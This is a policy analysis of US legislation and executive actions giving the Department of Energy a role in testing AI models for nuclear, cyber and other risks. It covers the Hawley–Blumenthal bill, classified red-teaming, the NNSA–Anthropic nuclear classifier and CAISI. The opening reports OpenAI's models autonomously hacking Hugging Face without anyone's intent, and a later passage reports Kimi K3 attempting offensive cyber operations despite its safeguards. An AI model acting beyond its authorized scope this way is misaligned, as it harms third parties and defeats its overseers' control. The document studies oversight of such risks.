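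In 2026, OpenAI's models autonomously hacked the AI startup Hugging Face, which no one at OpenAI had intended. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that lawmakers from both parties cited the incident when they introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". The 2024 taxonomy would have covered the incident well, under both cyber threats and autonomous action, but the accompanying program would have had no power over OpenAI before or after the hack.

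### What Executive Order 14110 asked of DOE

The risk program came from Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The bill's findings cited section 4.1(b) of the order, which gave the secretary of energy 270 days to plan DOE's testbeds and tools for evaluating AI models, and to carry out the plan as far as existing law and funding allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to detect whether a model could produce nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. S. 4664 reused that list, including the odd use of "nonproliferation" as a kind of threat, and added radiological threats.

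Much of the rest of the bill also matches the order. In Department of Energy's *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023), a blog post from the day after the signing, the department listed four tasks that it would lead:

- developing tools to evaluate and reduce AI risks
- working with partners to build foundation models for science, energy and national security
- training 500 new researchers by 2025
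- setting up an office to coordinate AI and other emerging technologies

All four have a counterpart in S. 4664, down to the number of researchers.

The order was more specific than the bill about how to evaluate models. DOE's tools had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do, so that they would not be outdated by the time they were ready. DOE had to develop guardrails as well as tests, and to consult AI companies, academics, civil society groups and outside evaluators as appropriate. It also had to do the work "solely" to guard against the threats. The bill dropped that restriction, which could have mattered because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. A report that a model was very good at finding software flaws would interest the agency for both purposes.

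The compulsory part of the order was section 4.2, which directed the Commerce Department to make companies report their plans to train powerful models, how they protected the finished models, and the results of their red-team tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. S. 4664 included DOE's part of the order but not the requirements on companies.

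DOE's 270-day deadline fell on 26 July 2024, 16 days after Manchin and Murkowski introduced their bill. That day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) listed the testbeds and evaluation tools as complete. By the end of October, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) added that DOE had used the tools to test models for risks to nuclear security.

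The department gave more detail in *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. Seven laboratories had dedicated AI testbeds, from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. Staff used some of them for red-teaming, and DOE shared its machines with several other agencies. However, most of the page is about trying out new chips, which the laboratories had done for decades. None of these accounts included the name of a model, the number of tests or any results, so outsiders could not judge how good DOE's work was.

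Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. In July 2024, Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) had wrongly suggested that a second Trump administration would find the order much harder to repeal if agencies had finished most of its tasks. On 23 January 2025, Trump signed another order, which Counsel Stack reproduces, telling officials to find actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. Agencies then had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" those actions as appropriate.

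DOE could still evaluate models after the revocation ended its duty to do so. *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (Department of Energy, 2026) describes the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which DOE and Lawrence Livermore opened in April 2026. Utilities and their suppliers upload models they use to plan or run the grid, and the testbed runs attacks on them. It measures how likely each model is to misbehave or leak private data, so utilities can compare products before buying.

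This work is close to item (viii) of the committee's taxonomy, and DOE did it without the bill. But Mjölnir tests only whether someone can attack a model. It does not test whether the model can help someone attack the grid, and it covers only what users choose to upload.

DOE's stated interest in model testing also seems to have shifted since the 2023 order, which called for evaluating dangers. DOE's *What is Super Intelligence?* describes the department's model assessments mainly in terms of scientific capabilities.

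### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would make evaluation by DOE mandatory. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025) presented the bill as a way to track threats to national security, civil liberties and labor protections. The bill has almost everything that section 4(c) lacked.

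| | S. 4664, section 4(c), both texts | S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system relevant to DOE's missions | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Companies' duties | None | Take part, and hand over code, training data, model weights and other details on request |
| Deadline to start | None of its own | 90 days |
| Penalty | None | At least $1 million a day, and no right to release the model |
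| Results | Findings in an annual report to Congress | Formal report to the developer; recommendations to Congress within 360 days, then yearly updates |
| End date | None | Seven years, unless Congress renews it |

The Hawley–Blumenthal trigger is the same number as in Biden's order, but it counts training operations rather than parameters, the measure used in S. 4664. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was on the border of "frontier AI" under the 2024 bill, but training it took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb, about a thirtieth of the Hawley–Blumenthal trigger. The secretary could propose a different definition, but each change would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

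If the model suspected of helping hackers were above the trigger, its developer would be covered by the law as soon as it took steps to start a training run. DOE could demand the model's weights (its trained parameters) and test the model without its safeguards. The testers would have to use jailbreaks (ways of getting around safeguards) at least as strong as those they expected from real attackers. A company that refused would owe at least $365 million a year and could not lawfully release the model.

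But the bill does not require a model to meet any standard in testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* correctly reported that developers would have to submit their models for testing before releasing them. The ban on release, however, depends only on whether the developer has taken part and handed over what DOE asked for. A company that cooperated fully could release its model immediately after a very poor test report. DOE might have some leverage through delay, since the bill does not define taking part or limit how long the tests can last.

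The program seems to be meant mainly as a source of evidence for later laws. Among other things, DOE would have to propose options for managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". It would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent system of oversight. If it took all 90 days allowed for setting up the program, it would have about nine months for testing before the recommendation was due.

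Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog commentary, argued that this was already a "de facto regulatory scheme" because companies had to provide information or pay a penalty. It predicted that the scheme would certainly grow into active regulation, and noted that the bill provides no new money. The description seems fair, but the prediction is too confident for a program that would end after seven years by default. The lack of new money may be the bigger problem, since DOE would have to find expert red teams and secure computers for the world's most powerful models within its existing budget.

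The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, not the Energy committee, because Commerce has the stronger claim to regulate companies. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the bill's sponsors were still trying to get a vote a year later. They wrote to congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited recent hacking by AI agents. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before the November elections, and President Trump had just called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

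Wider Senate talks on AI safety also stalled. At the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the elections. Hawley then turned to making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). A week later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework, which included federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). S. 2938 will expire, as S. 4664 did, unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027.

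### Building AI and judging it

The bill would have placed the risk program inside FASST, whose main job was to build and deploy AI. The Secretary of Energy would have answered to Congress both for whether DOE's models were the best in their class and for whether they were safe, which would have given the secretary a reason to judge those models leniently.

This worry has a precedent in DOE's history. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics argued for years that the promotion weakened the regulation. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the research and weapons work to an agency that later became part of DOE. Section 4(c) would have combined the two roles again for AI, by having DOE, which inherited the promotional side, also evaluate the technology's risks.

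The comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission is imperfect because the commission could license a reactor or refuse to, whereas section 4(c) gave DOE no such decision to make. People who train large models also tend to be good at testing them, so completely separating development from testing would sacrifice some expertise. As a partial solution, DOE could have had one laboratory test what another had built, just as Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's judgments about warheads. The bill neither required nor prevented this.

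DOE's relations with companies are probably a bigger problem than its own models. AMD paid for part of Lux, and Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on a classified machine, although the department describes its testbeds as a "neutral platform". A laboratory that depends on a company for chips or models may hesitate to publish something damaging about it. Under S. 4664, a company could also have declined to take part, perhaps because it did not want a competitor examining its unreleased work.

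Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill it would not have that choice. DOE, which has said it wants to train frontier models for open science, could demand the code, data and weights of companies that train such models. The bill has no rule to keep that material from DOE's own model builders. The conflict of mission is therefore a moderate objection to the 2024 bill and a serious one to the 2025 bill. A paragraph in the 2025 bill on who may see the material and what they may use it for could meet much of the objection.

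### Duplicating Commerce

Biden's order had divided the work between Commerce and DOE, with some overlap. Commerce was to write guidelines for red-teaming and develop benchmarks, with a focus on cybersecurity and biosecurity, while DOE was to build tools for nuclear, chemical, biological and energy threats. In October 2024, a national security memorandum made Commerce's AI Safety Institute the center of the government's testing of advanced models. The institute already had agreements with two leading developers to test their models before release.

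The committee sent its version of S. 4664 to the Senate less than a month later, with cyber threats, deception and autonomous action still on DOE's list. To prevent overlap, section 4(c) required only that DOE consult the commerce secretary. A company might have received two requests to test the same model for the same skill, and could have favored whichever agency asked easier questions.

Supporters of a DOE program can reply that some tests need DOE's expertise. To judge whether a model's advice on warhead design is correct, a tester has to know the right answer, and most people in government who know it work for DOE or its laboratories. DOE and its laboratories also have decades of experience with the control systems of power plants and grids. This expertise had received little outside attention. In September 2024, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation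 at DOE* called DOE's role in national AI policy "vastly understudied".

The bill might also have reduced duplication inside DOE. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist, told Axios that Congress saw a chance to get the laboratories "talking to each other". If all 17 used one taxonomy, a result from Sandia would be easier to compare with one from Argonne.

The reply about expertise works for only some of the nine risks. It is very strong for nuclear weapons information and strong for threats to the energy system. DOE has good scientists on biological threats, but so do the health agencies, and the NSA probably knows more about cyberattacks. DOE's history gives it no special understanding of deceptive models or public trust. It has even less claim to expertise on civil liberties and labor markets, which S. 2938 would also have it assess.

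The Trump administration has not put DOE at the center of model testing either. In June 2026 the president ordered a review process in which the government asks companies for up to 30 days of early access to their most powerful models. According to CIO Dive, he told the departments of Homeland Security and the Treasury, the national cyber director, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (part of Commerce) to decide which models qualify.

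A narrower section 4(c) would have been easier to defend. It could have made DOE responsible for nuclear and energy risks, required it to test for those risks when Commerce asked, and left testing for deception and general hacking ability to the institute that was already doing it.

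## Testing AI models with classified information

The provisions of S. 4664 on computing, models and risks would have given DOE most of what it needs to test AI models with classified information, though they never use the phrase "classified testing". The relevant wording is the same in the Senate bill as introduced and in the committee's version.

The bill would have required the energy secretary to support "unclassified and classified high-performance computing systems and AI platforms" in DOE facilities. It would also have required research on AI risks to include "unclassified and classified data platforms". The first item in its risk taxonomy was AI's ability "to generate information at a given classification level". Testing for this ability requires someone who knows the classified information to check the model's answers on a computer approved to hold them.

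The bill provided for the computers, the data and the subject of a test, but it never required DOE to run one. The U.S. Senate bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would explicitly have DOE offer "standardized and classified testing and evaluation" of advanced AI systems.

### Restricted Data

The government classifies most of its secrets under an executive order, at three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. To classify information, an official has to decide that disclosing it would damage national security. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a dangerous discovery that a biologist makes without government involvement is generally not classified.

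The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Unlike other classified information, Restricted Data does not need an official to classify it first, and it does not matter who produced it. Lawyers call it "born secret". Under the Act's wording, a physicist who worked out a new weapon design at home would have produced Restricted Data.

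The courts have never settled how far the government can enforce this against private citizens. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. An AI model that combined public papers into a correct weapon design would raise the same question, and the design might be stored on a company's ordinary servers.

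The main consequence for testing is that an AI company cannot lawfully hold the correct answers. It can hire physicists and write its own questions, but DOE cannot give the answers to people without clearances or let the company keep them in an ordinary office. Testing is easier in biology, because a company can hire virologists to write and mark a test largely from published research.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body, ran into this problem when it held workshops on nuclear risks in 2025. Its *Research Update* (2026) reports that experts thought progress would be hard without deep nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. The Forum therefore studied the security of civilian nuclear plants and materials instead of weapons.

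The same experts cautioned against putting too much weight on testing models for nuclear knowledge, because a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting the nuclear material. They suggested that guarding this material better may be more useful than testing AI. Their argument seems right for a terrorist group, but it is less convincing for a government that already has enriched uranium or plutonium and lacks experience in designing weapons.

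### How a classified test works

Suppose a company has a new model, and the NNSA wants to know whether it would help somebody build a nuclear weapon.

The NNSA first needs access to the model. An ordinary customer account would let the company see the questions, which can reveal secrets, so for the sensitive part of the test the company has to put a copy of the model on a machine inside a secure network. The company will probably want a contract that covers who can use the copy, who can see the weights and when the NNSA has to delete them.

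The computer used for the test needs official approval to hold information at the test's classification level, and it has no connection to the public internet. Everything the model writes stays on that computer until a reviewer has checked it, since nobody can know beforehand whether an answer will be classified.

Experts with the right clearances then question the model. They can run a fixed set of questions automatically, which makes it easy to compare models. They can also hold long conversations while posing as someone trying to build a weapon. Ideally they test both the version the public will get and a version with weaker safeguards or extra training, because anyone who steals or downloads a model can make the same changes.

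The experts also have to judge the answers, because a fluent answer may contain a mistake that only a weapons designer would notice. Advice that leads a bomb maker to a dead end poses little danger, and a correct answer matters only if it provides uplift, meaning help that the bomb maker could not easily get elsewhere.

The NNSA then has to decide what to tell the company. If it tells engineers without clearances that a particular answer from the model was right, it has confirmed a secret to them. A reviewer therefore has to prepare a version of the findings that the company can lawfully receive. This might include an overall level of concern, subjects the model should avoid, or warning signs to look for in users' conversations. The company can then retrain the model or build a filter, and the NNSA can test it again.

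### What can go wrong

The company can stop this process at the start by refusing to provide the weights. The NNSA could still ask unclassified questions over the internet, but it could not use its best questions or retrain the model. The company might have good reasons to refuse, because the weights of a leading model are extremely valuable and a second copy in another building gives spies another place to steal them.

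Secrecy also makes the results less useful. A company can announce that the government has tested its model, but the public cannot tell whether the model did well or badly. Other companies cannot learn from the model's failures. Members of Congress can receive classified reports but cannot discuss them publicly.

Outsiders cannot check the grading. The people who write the questions and grade the model's answers would mostly work for the NNSA or its laboratories. A second weapons laboratory could repeat the test, which would catch careless mistakes but might not catch an assumption that all the laboratories share. Even a well-run test that finds nothing shows only that these testers did not get a dangerous answer in the time they had.

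### The NNSA's work with Anthropic

The NNSA was already testing Anthropic's models when Manchin and Murkowski introduced their bill. It had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which made the project public that November. The pilot then moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run through February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company prepared the model for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services.

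Anthropic did not disclose the findings, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. Claude 3 Sonnet was already on sale when the project started, so the NNSA's work could improve later safeguards but not affect the decision to release that model. The tests also soon became outdated, as Anthropic released the successor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the last week of February 2025, just as the pilot was due to end.

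The partnership survived the change of president, though Axios had wondered whether such partnerships would. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic started to build a safeguard together, which Anthropic described in 2025. It is a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign ones.

The NNSA could not share classified information while the two sides designed the classifier, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. The NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to draw up a list of nuclear risk indicators at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's team. Anthropic then built the classifier from this list.

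To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some harmful and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which could check them against the expected labels without having to read real users' conversations. Anthropic then made changes based on the NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the process.

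In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 3.8% of the whole test set and 5.2% of the harmful prompts. Harmful prompts must therefore have been about 73% of the set (3.8 divided by 5.2).

Real traffic is very different, because hardly anyone who asks about nuclear energy or nuclear history is building a bomb. A test with few harmless prompts is a poor measure of false alarms. If the set had 400 prompts, only about 110 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a one in three chance of flagging none of them.

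Even a 1% false positive rate would matter in practice. If there were 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 20 harmful ones, the classifier would flag about 1,000 of the harmless ones and 19 of the harmful ones, and someone would have to tell them apart.

Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. These examples are encouraging, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic, so it is hard to say how well the classifier works outside the test.

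The classifier also has limits that better accuracy would not remove. Anthropic can run it because conversations with Claude pass through servers the company controls, but someone who downloads another company's model can run that model without any filter. The classifier detects suspicious conversations but does not measure whether the model's answers would help build a weapon. Only the red-teaming could measure that, and its results are still secret.

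The red-teaming and the classifier correspond to what the bill called evaluation and mitigation. This work is probably the best example of what the bill's AI risk program might have produced. DOE did it without the bill, because a company wanted to take part.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

Los Alamos runs OpenAI models on a classified computer for a different purpose. Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, moved to a classified network in 2025. That August, the National Nuclear Security Administration announced in *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) that the laboratory was running OpenAI's latest o-series models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Scientists at all three weapons laboratories share the machine to study subjects that include how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats.

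This kind of use differs from evaluation. A scientist who asks the model to help analyze an experiment wants a good answer and already has permission to know it. An evaluator wants to know what the model would tell someone without that permission, and would therefore worry if it solved a hard weapons problem, even though the scientist would welcome the result.

Venado's users may still learn a lot about what the models can do, but ordinary use does not produce scores for comparing one model with the next. And if users give a model classified documents, its answers do not show what it could have produced from public information alone.

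Using a model and testing it require many of the same things, such as a secure machine, cleared staff and a company willing to put its model on a government network, so an agreement to use a model could make it easier to test later. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) also noted that Los Alamos had worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing its models' reasoning. In December 2025, Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported that the NNSA was asking companies, universities and others about classified environments for developing and deploying AI. Machines built for that work could probably also run evaluations.

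### DOE's orders to test, and how they ended

For about 19 months, DOE had explicit instructions to test AI models for nuclear risks, under the national security memorandum that President Biden issued on 24 October 2024 (reproduced by the American Presidency Project). The memorandum assigned Commerce's AI Safety Institute to lead unclassified testing for most risks, but not for nuclear risk, "the assessment of which shall be led by DOE".

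The memorandum was far more precise than S. 4664. It required DOE, working mainly through the NNSA, to try within 120 days to develop a way to test models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risks, using Restricted Data where needed. The work included automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers, and technical and legal arrangements for moving companies' models into secure facilities.

The bill would have given DOE 180 days to develop the ability to complete an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model at the right classification level. DOE would have to test models as received and, where appropriate, with changes that might make them more capable. A yearly report to the president would cover the findings, any corrective action needed, and whether the methods were good enough.

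The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) presented this as leading nuclear safety testing for the whole government. Earlier in 2024, DOE and Commerce also signed an agreement to work together on testing advanced models, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

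The memorandum went beyond nuclear weapons. It gave DOE 270 days to set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests on chemical and biological threats. Officials planning such tests had to consider how to keep other countries from mistaking them for weapons development. The risk is real because a secret government project to test how well AI helps with biological weapons could easily look like a biological weapons program.

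Another provision concerned the first item in S. 4664's risk taxonomy. AI systems had already extracted hidden information from redacted and anonymized data, so agencies had to consider whether to change how they declassify documents. A document that is safe to release when only people read it might not be safe once a model can compare it with thousands of others.

The committee reported its version of S. 4664 four weeks later without these testing deadlines. It could have given the nuclear part a basis in law by copying a few paragraphs.

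The deadlines all fell after President Trump took office, and the testing remained voluntary for companies. On 5 June 2026, he replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's summary, *Fact Sheet* (2026), called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly. Its testing provisions concern whether the systems the government adopts are reliable and secure, and it makes the NSA and other defense and intelligence officials responsible for the test methods. It directs DOE to help willing companies protect their technology, possibly through joint red-team exercises. DOE must also apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission and help plan secure computing facilities and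 an AI "test range".

The public text no longer requires DOE to test companies' models for nuclear risks, but it does not forbid such testing, and DOE is still responsible for Restricted Data. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which might contain a nuclear testing duty. If S. 4664 had become law, DOE would still have had a public duty to run a risk program that covered nuclear weapons information, though it would not have had to test any particular model.

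### CAISI and its unpublished results

Commerce's testing body, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has become the main government contact for AI companies. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards.

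The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" there, which is stronger than the announcement's wording. The figure of 40 covers all of CAISI's evaluations up to that date, and NIST did not say how many used classified information. DOE's experts can contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security.

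The government has since released less information about this work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May Commerce removed the web pages describing the three agreements and gave no explanation. In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while officials carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

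Some findings still became public. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI was no longer publishing its results on Chinese models. But Khanna (2026) also quoted a joint CAISI and British evaluation from July, which found that the safeguards on Moonshot AI's new Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Secrecy is easier to justify for a detailed report on which nuclear questions a model answered correctly than for a report that a Chinese model's safeguards are weak. The first could help a weapons program, while the second mostly helps people deciding whether to use the model.

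### Executive Order 14409 and the hidden framework

The new executive order, number 14409, dates from 2 June 2026, three days before the memorandum. It set up the review process in which companies can give the government early access to their models. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". It does not mention nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or DOE. The department could take part only as one of the "other agencies" that officials may bring in "as appropriate".

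Officials were to develop a classified set of benchmarks and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order has the director of the NSA decide which models qualify, in consultation with other officials, although CIO Dive listed several departments and offices as making that decision. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory license.

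The government's instructions on testing since 2024 therefore give DOE very different roles:

| Document | What it covers | Who leads | DOE's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum, October 2024 (rescinded June 2026) | Nuclear, cyber, chemical, biological and other risks from AI models | Commerce for most unclassified testing, the NSA for classified cyber testing | Leads nuclear and radiological testing |
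| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | National security risks from three companies' models | CAISI | Can provide experts |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Cyber capabilities of the most advanced models | The NSA director decides which models qualify | Not named |
| National security memorandum, June 2026 | AI that the government itself uses, and the security of AI companies | Defense and intelligence officials | Helps companies with security; no nuclear testing duty in the public text |

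The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House confirmed that they had met the deadline, but would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

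The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. According to a few leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government would keep the models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September.

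The government has a reasonable case for classifying the benchmarks. If companies knew the questions, they could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn something from the questions. The reason for hiding an unclassified framework is less clear, since it presumably describes how companies submit models and how officials protect them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed other weaknesses. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks. Keeping sensitive details of many models in federal systems could also attract spies and hackers. The order provides no new money.

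The process may be less voluntary than it looks. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That action may make companies hesitate to refuse a request for early access.

This system also has no outside check. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody independent can catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centers do the checking, since they already have secure buildings and cleared staff and do not depend on money from AI developers. Its examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a MITRE center that does national security engineering.

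Sixteen of DOE's 17 national laboratories have the same legal status as those centers, so the proposal suggests a way for DOE to take part in cyber testing without running it. DOE would have to choose the laboratory carefully, because Los Alamos, which has the secure computers and the experience, also relies on OpenAI's models for its own research.

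## The money: what the bill authorized and what the committee removed

As introduced, S. 4664 authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total, for DOE's AI program. The annual amount was more than five times the $455 million the president requested for DOE's AI work. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the annual budget of DOE's whole Office of Science at around $8 billion, so the program could have grown to almost a third of that size. The version the committee reported authorized no sum for the program.

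Manchin argued that the bill would "safeguard taxpayer dollars" by using the existing laboratories instead of starting from scratch. Utility Dive, which quoted him, mistakenly called the $2.4 billion an "annual appropriation".

### How the introduced text divided $2.4 billion

The $2.4 billion was for section 4 only. Neither text authorized a sum for the permitting tools, the data center report or the Office of Critical and Emerging Technology.

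Section 4 of the U.S. Senate bill, as introduced, set two spending minimums. At least 10% of the section's money had to go to educating and training AI workers, or $240 million a year if Congress appropriated the full amount. Each research center had to receive at least $30 million a year, so the eight required centers would have needed at least another $240 million. If DOE kept the two amounts separate, the secretary would have had $1.92 billion a year, 80% of the total, to divide among everything else in the section.

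The bill did not require DOE to keep the centers' funding separate from the 10% for training. A center could have spent part of its $30 million on graduate students, and DOE could have counted that toward the 10%. The secretary's share would then have been somewhat larger, up to $2.16 billion in the unlikely case that the centers spent all their money on training.

Defense One's *Senators seek to advance AI capabilities at national labs* (2024) reported that the 10% applied to each center's funds. With eight centers at the minimum, that would have provided $24 million a year for education, a tenth of the real figure.

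The bill set no minimum for spending on the AI risk program. The secretary could have spent $500 million a year on it or $5 million, and it would have competed for money with supercomputers like Frontier, which cost about $600 million each. Risk evaluation mostly produces reports, some of them secret, so it gives a department less to announce than a new supercomputer or model does. That would probably have made the program an easy place to save money. The main check would have been an annual report to Congress stating the spending on each program.

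The center minimum of $30 million was less generous than it sounds. If a laboratory researcher costs $300,000 a year with benefits and overheads, which is probably on the low side, that pays for 100 people and no computers. Rick Stevens estimates that one foundation model takes about that many people.

The two minimums would also have been hard to meet together if Congress had appropriated much less than $2.4 billion, which was likely. The education share would have shrunk with the total, but each center would still have required $30 million. Below about $267 million a year, DOE could not have paid for eight centers and the education share separately. Under the introduced text, the $100 million that Senate appropriators recommended for FASST would have covered three centers and the education share, leaving nothing for data, shared computers or the risk program.

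The funding periods did not match either. The bill authorized money for five years from enactment, but it required each center to be funded for five to seven years, with a possible renewal for five more. A center that opened a year after enactment would have run past the end of the authorization even if it was funded for only five years.

### Who took the money out

| Provision | Introduced text | Reported text |
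|---|---|---|
| All of section 4 | $2.4 billion a year for five years | No sum |
| Education and training | At least 10% of the section 4 money | No minimum |
| Each research center | At least $30 million a year | No minimum |
| AI risk program | No minimum | No minimum |
| Counterintelligence review of foreign visitors | Not in the bill | "Such sums as may be necessary", fiscal years 2024–2032 |

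The bill's sponsors, Manchin and Murkowski, proposed these cuts themselves. The replacement text they filed with the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee omitted the $2.4 billion and both minimums. According to the committee's *Business Meeting to Consider Pending Legislation* (2024), it accepted the amendment and the bill by voice vote on 19 November, in one batch with dozens of other measures. Senators cast individually recorded votes on only five items that day, and S. 4664 was not among them, so the committee's record doesn't show what senators other than the sponsors thought about the money.

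The sponsors kept nearly all of the expensive duties, including the eight centers and the 500 new researchers. At $300,000 each, the researchers alone would have cost $150 million a year, more than the appropriators had recommended for all of FASST. The new U.S. Senate text added the instruction to consider using existing resources and made reducing costs one of the aims of the shared tools.

The only authorization left was for reviewing visitors and researchers from countries such as China and Russia who wanted access to the laboratories. It had no dollar limit and covered fiscal year 2024, which had ended seven weeks before the committee met, so the drafters may have copied it from an older bill.

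### No reason on record

Neither sponsor seems to have explained the change in public. Committees often publish a written report that explains a bill and includes a cost estimate from the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO), but Legilist (2024), a bill tracker, shows that Manchin reported S. 4664 "without written report". CBO does not appear to have published a separate estimate.

Manchin's opening remarks offer a possible clue. In the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Energy and Natural Resources Committee Clears Record Amount of Pending Legislation* (2024), he called himself "particularly proud" of the AI bill. He then said he expected several bills to "carry a score", meaning they would cost the government money. With the national debt above $35 trillion, he said, he would not let those bills go beyond the committee without a way to pay for them.

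He did not name the AI bill as one of them. By then the bill no longer included the $2.4 billion, and an authorization does not usually count as a cost under the budget rules that require offsets, because Congress still has to appropriate the money. His worry about debt may have led him to remove the figure anyway, but his remarks do not establish that it did.

The committee may also have removed the money to help the bill pass quickly. In the last weeks of a Congress, most small bills get through the Senate only if nobody objects, and $12 billion would have given senators a reason to object. The sponsors may also have thought that amount was too high to be useful. According to AGORA, a House bill included only $300 million a year.

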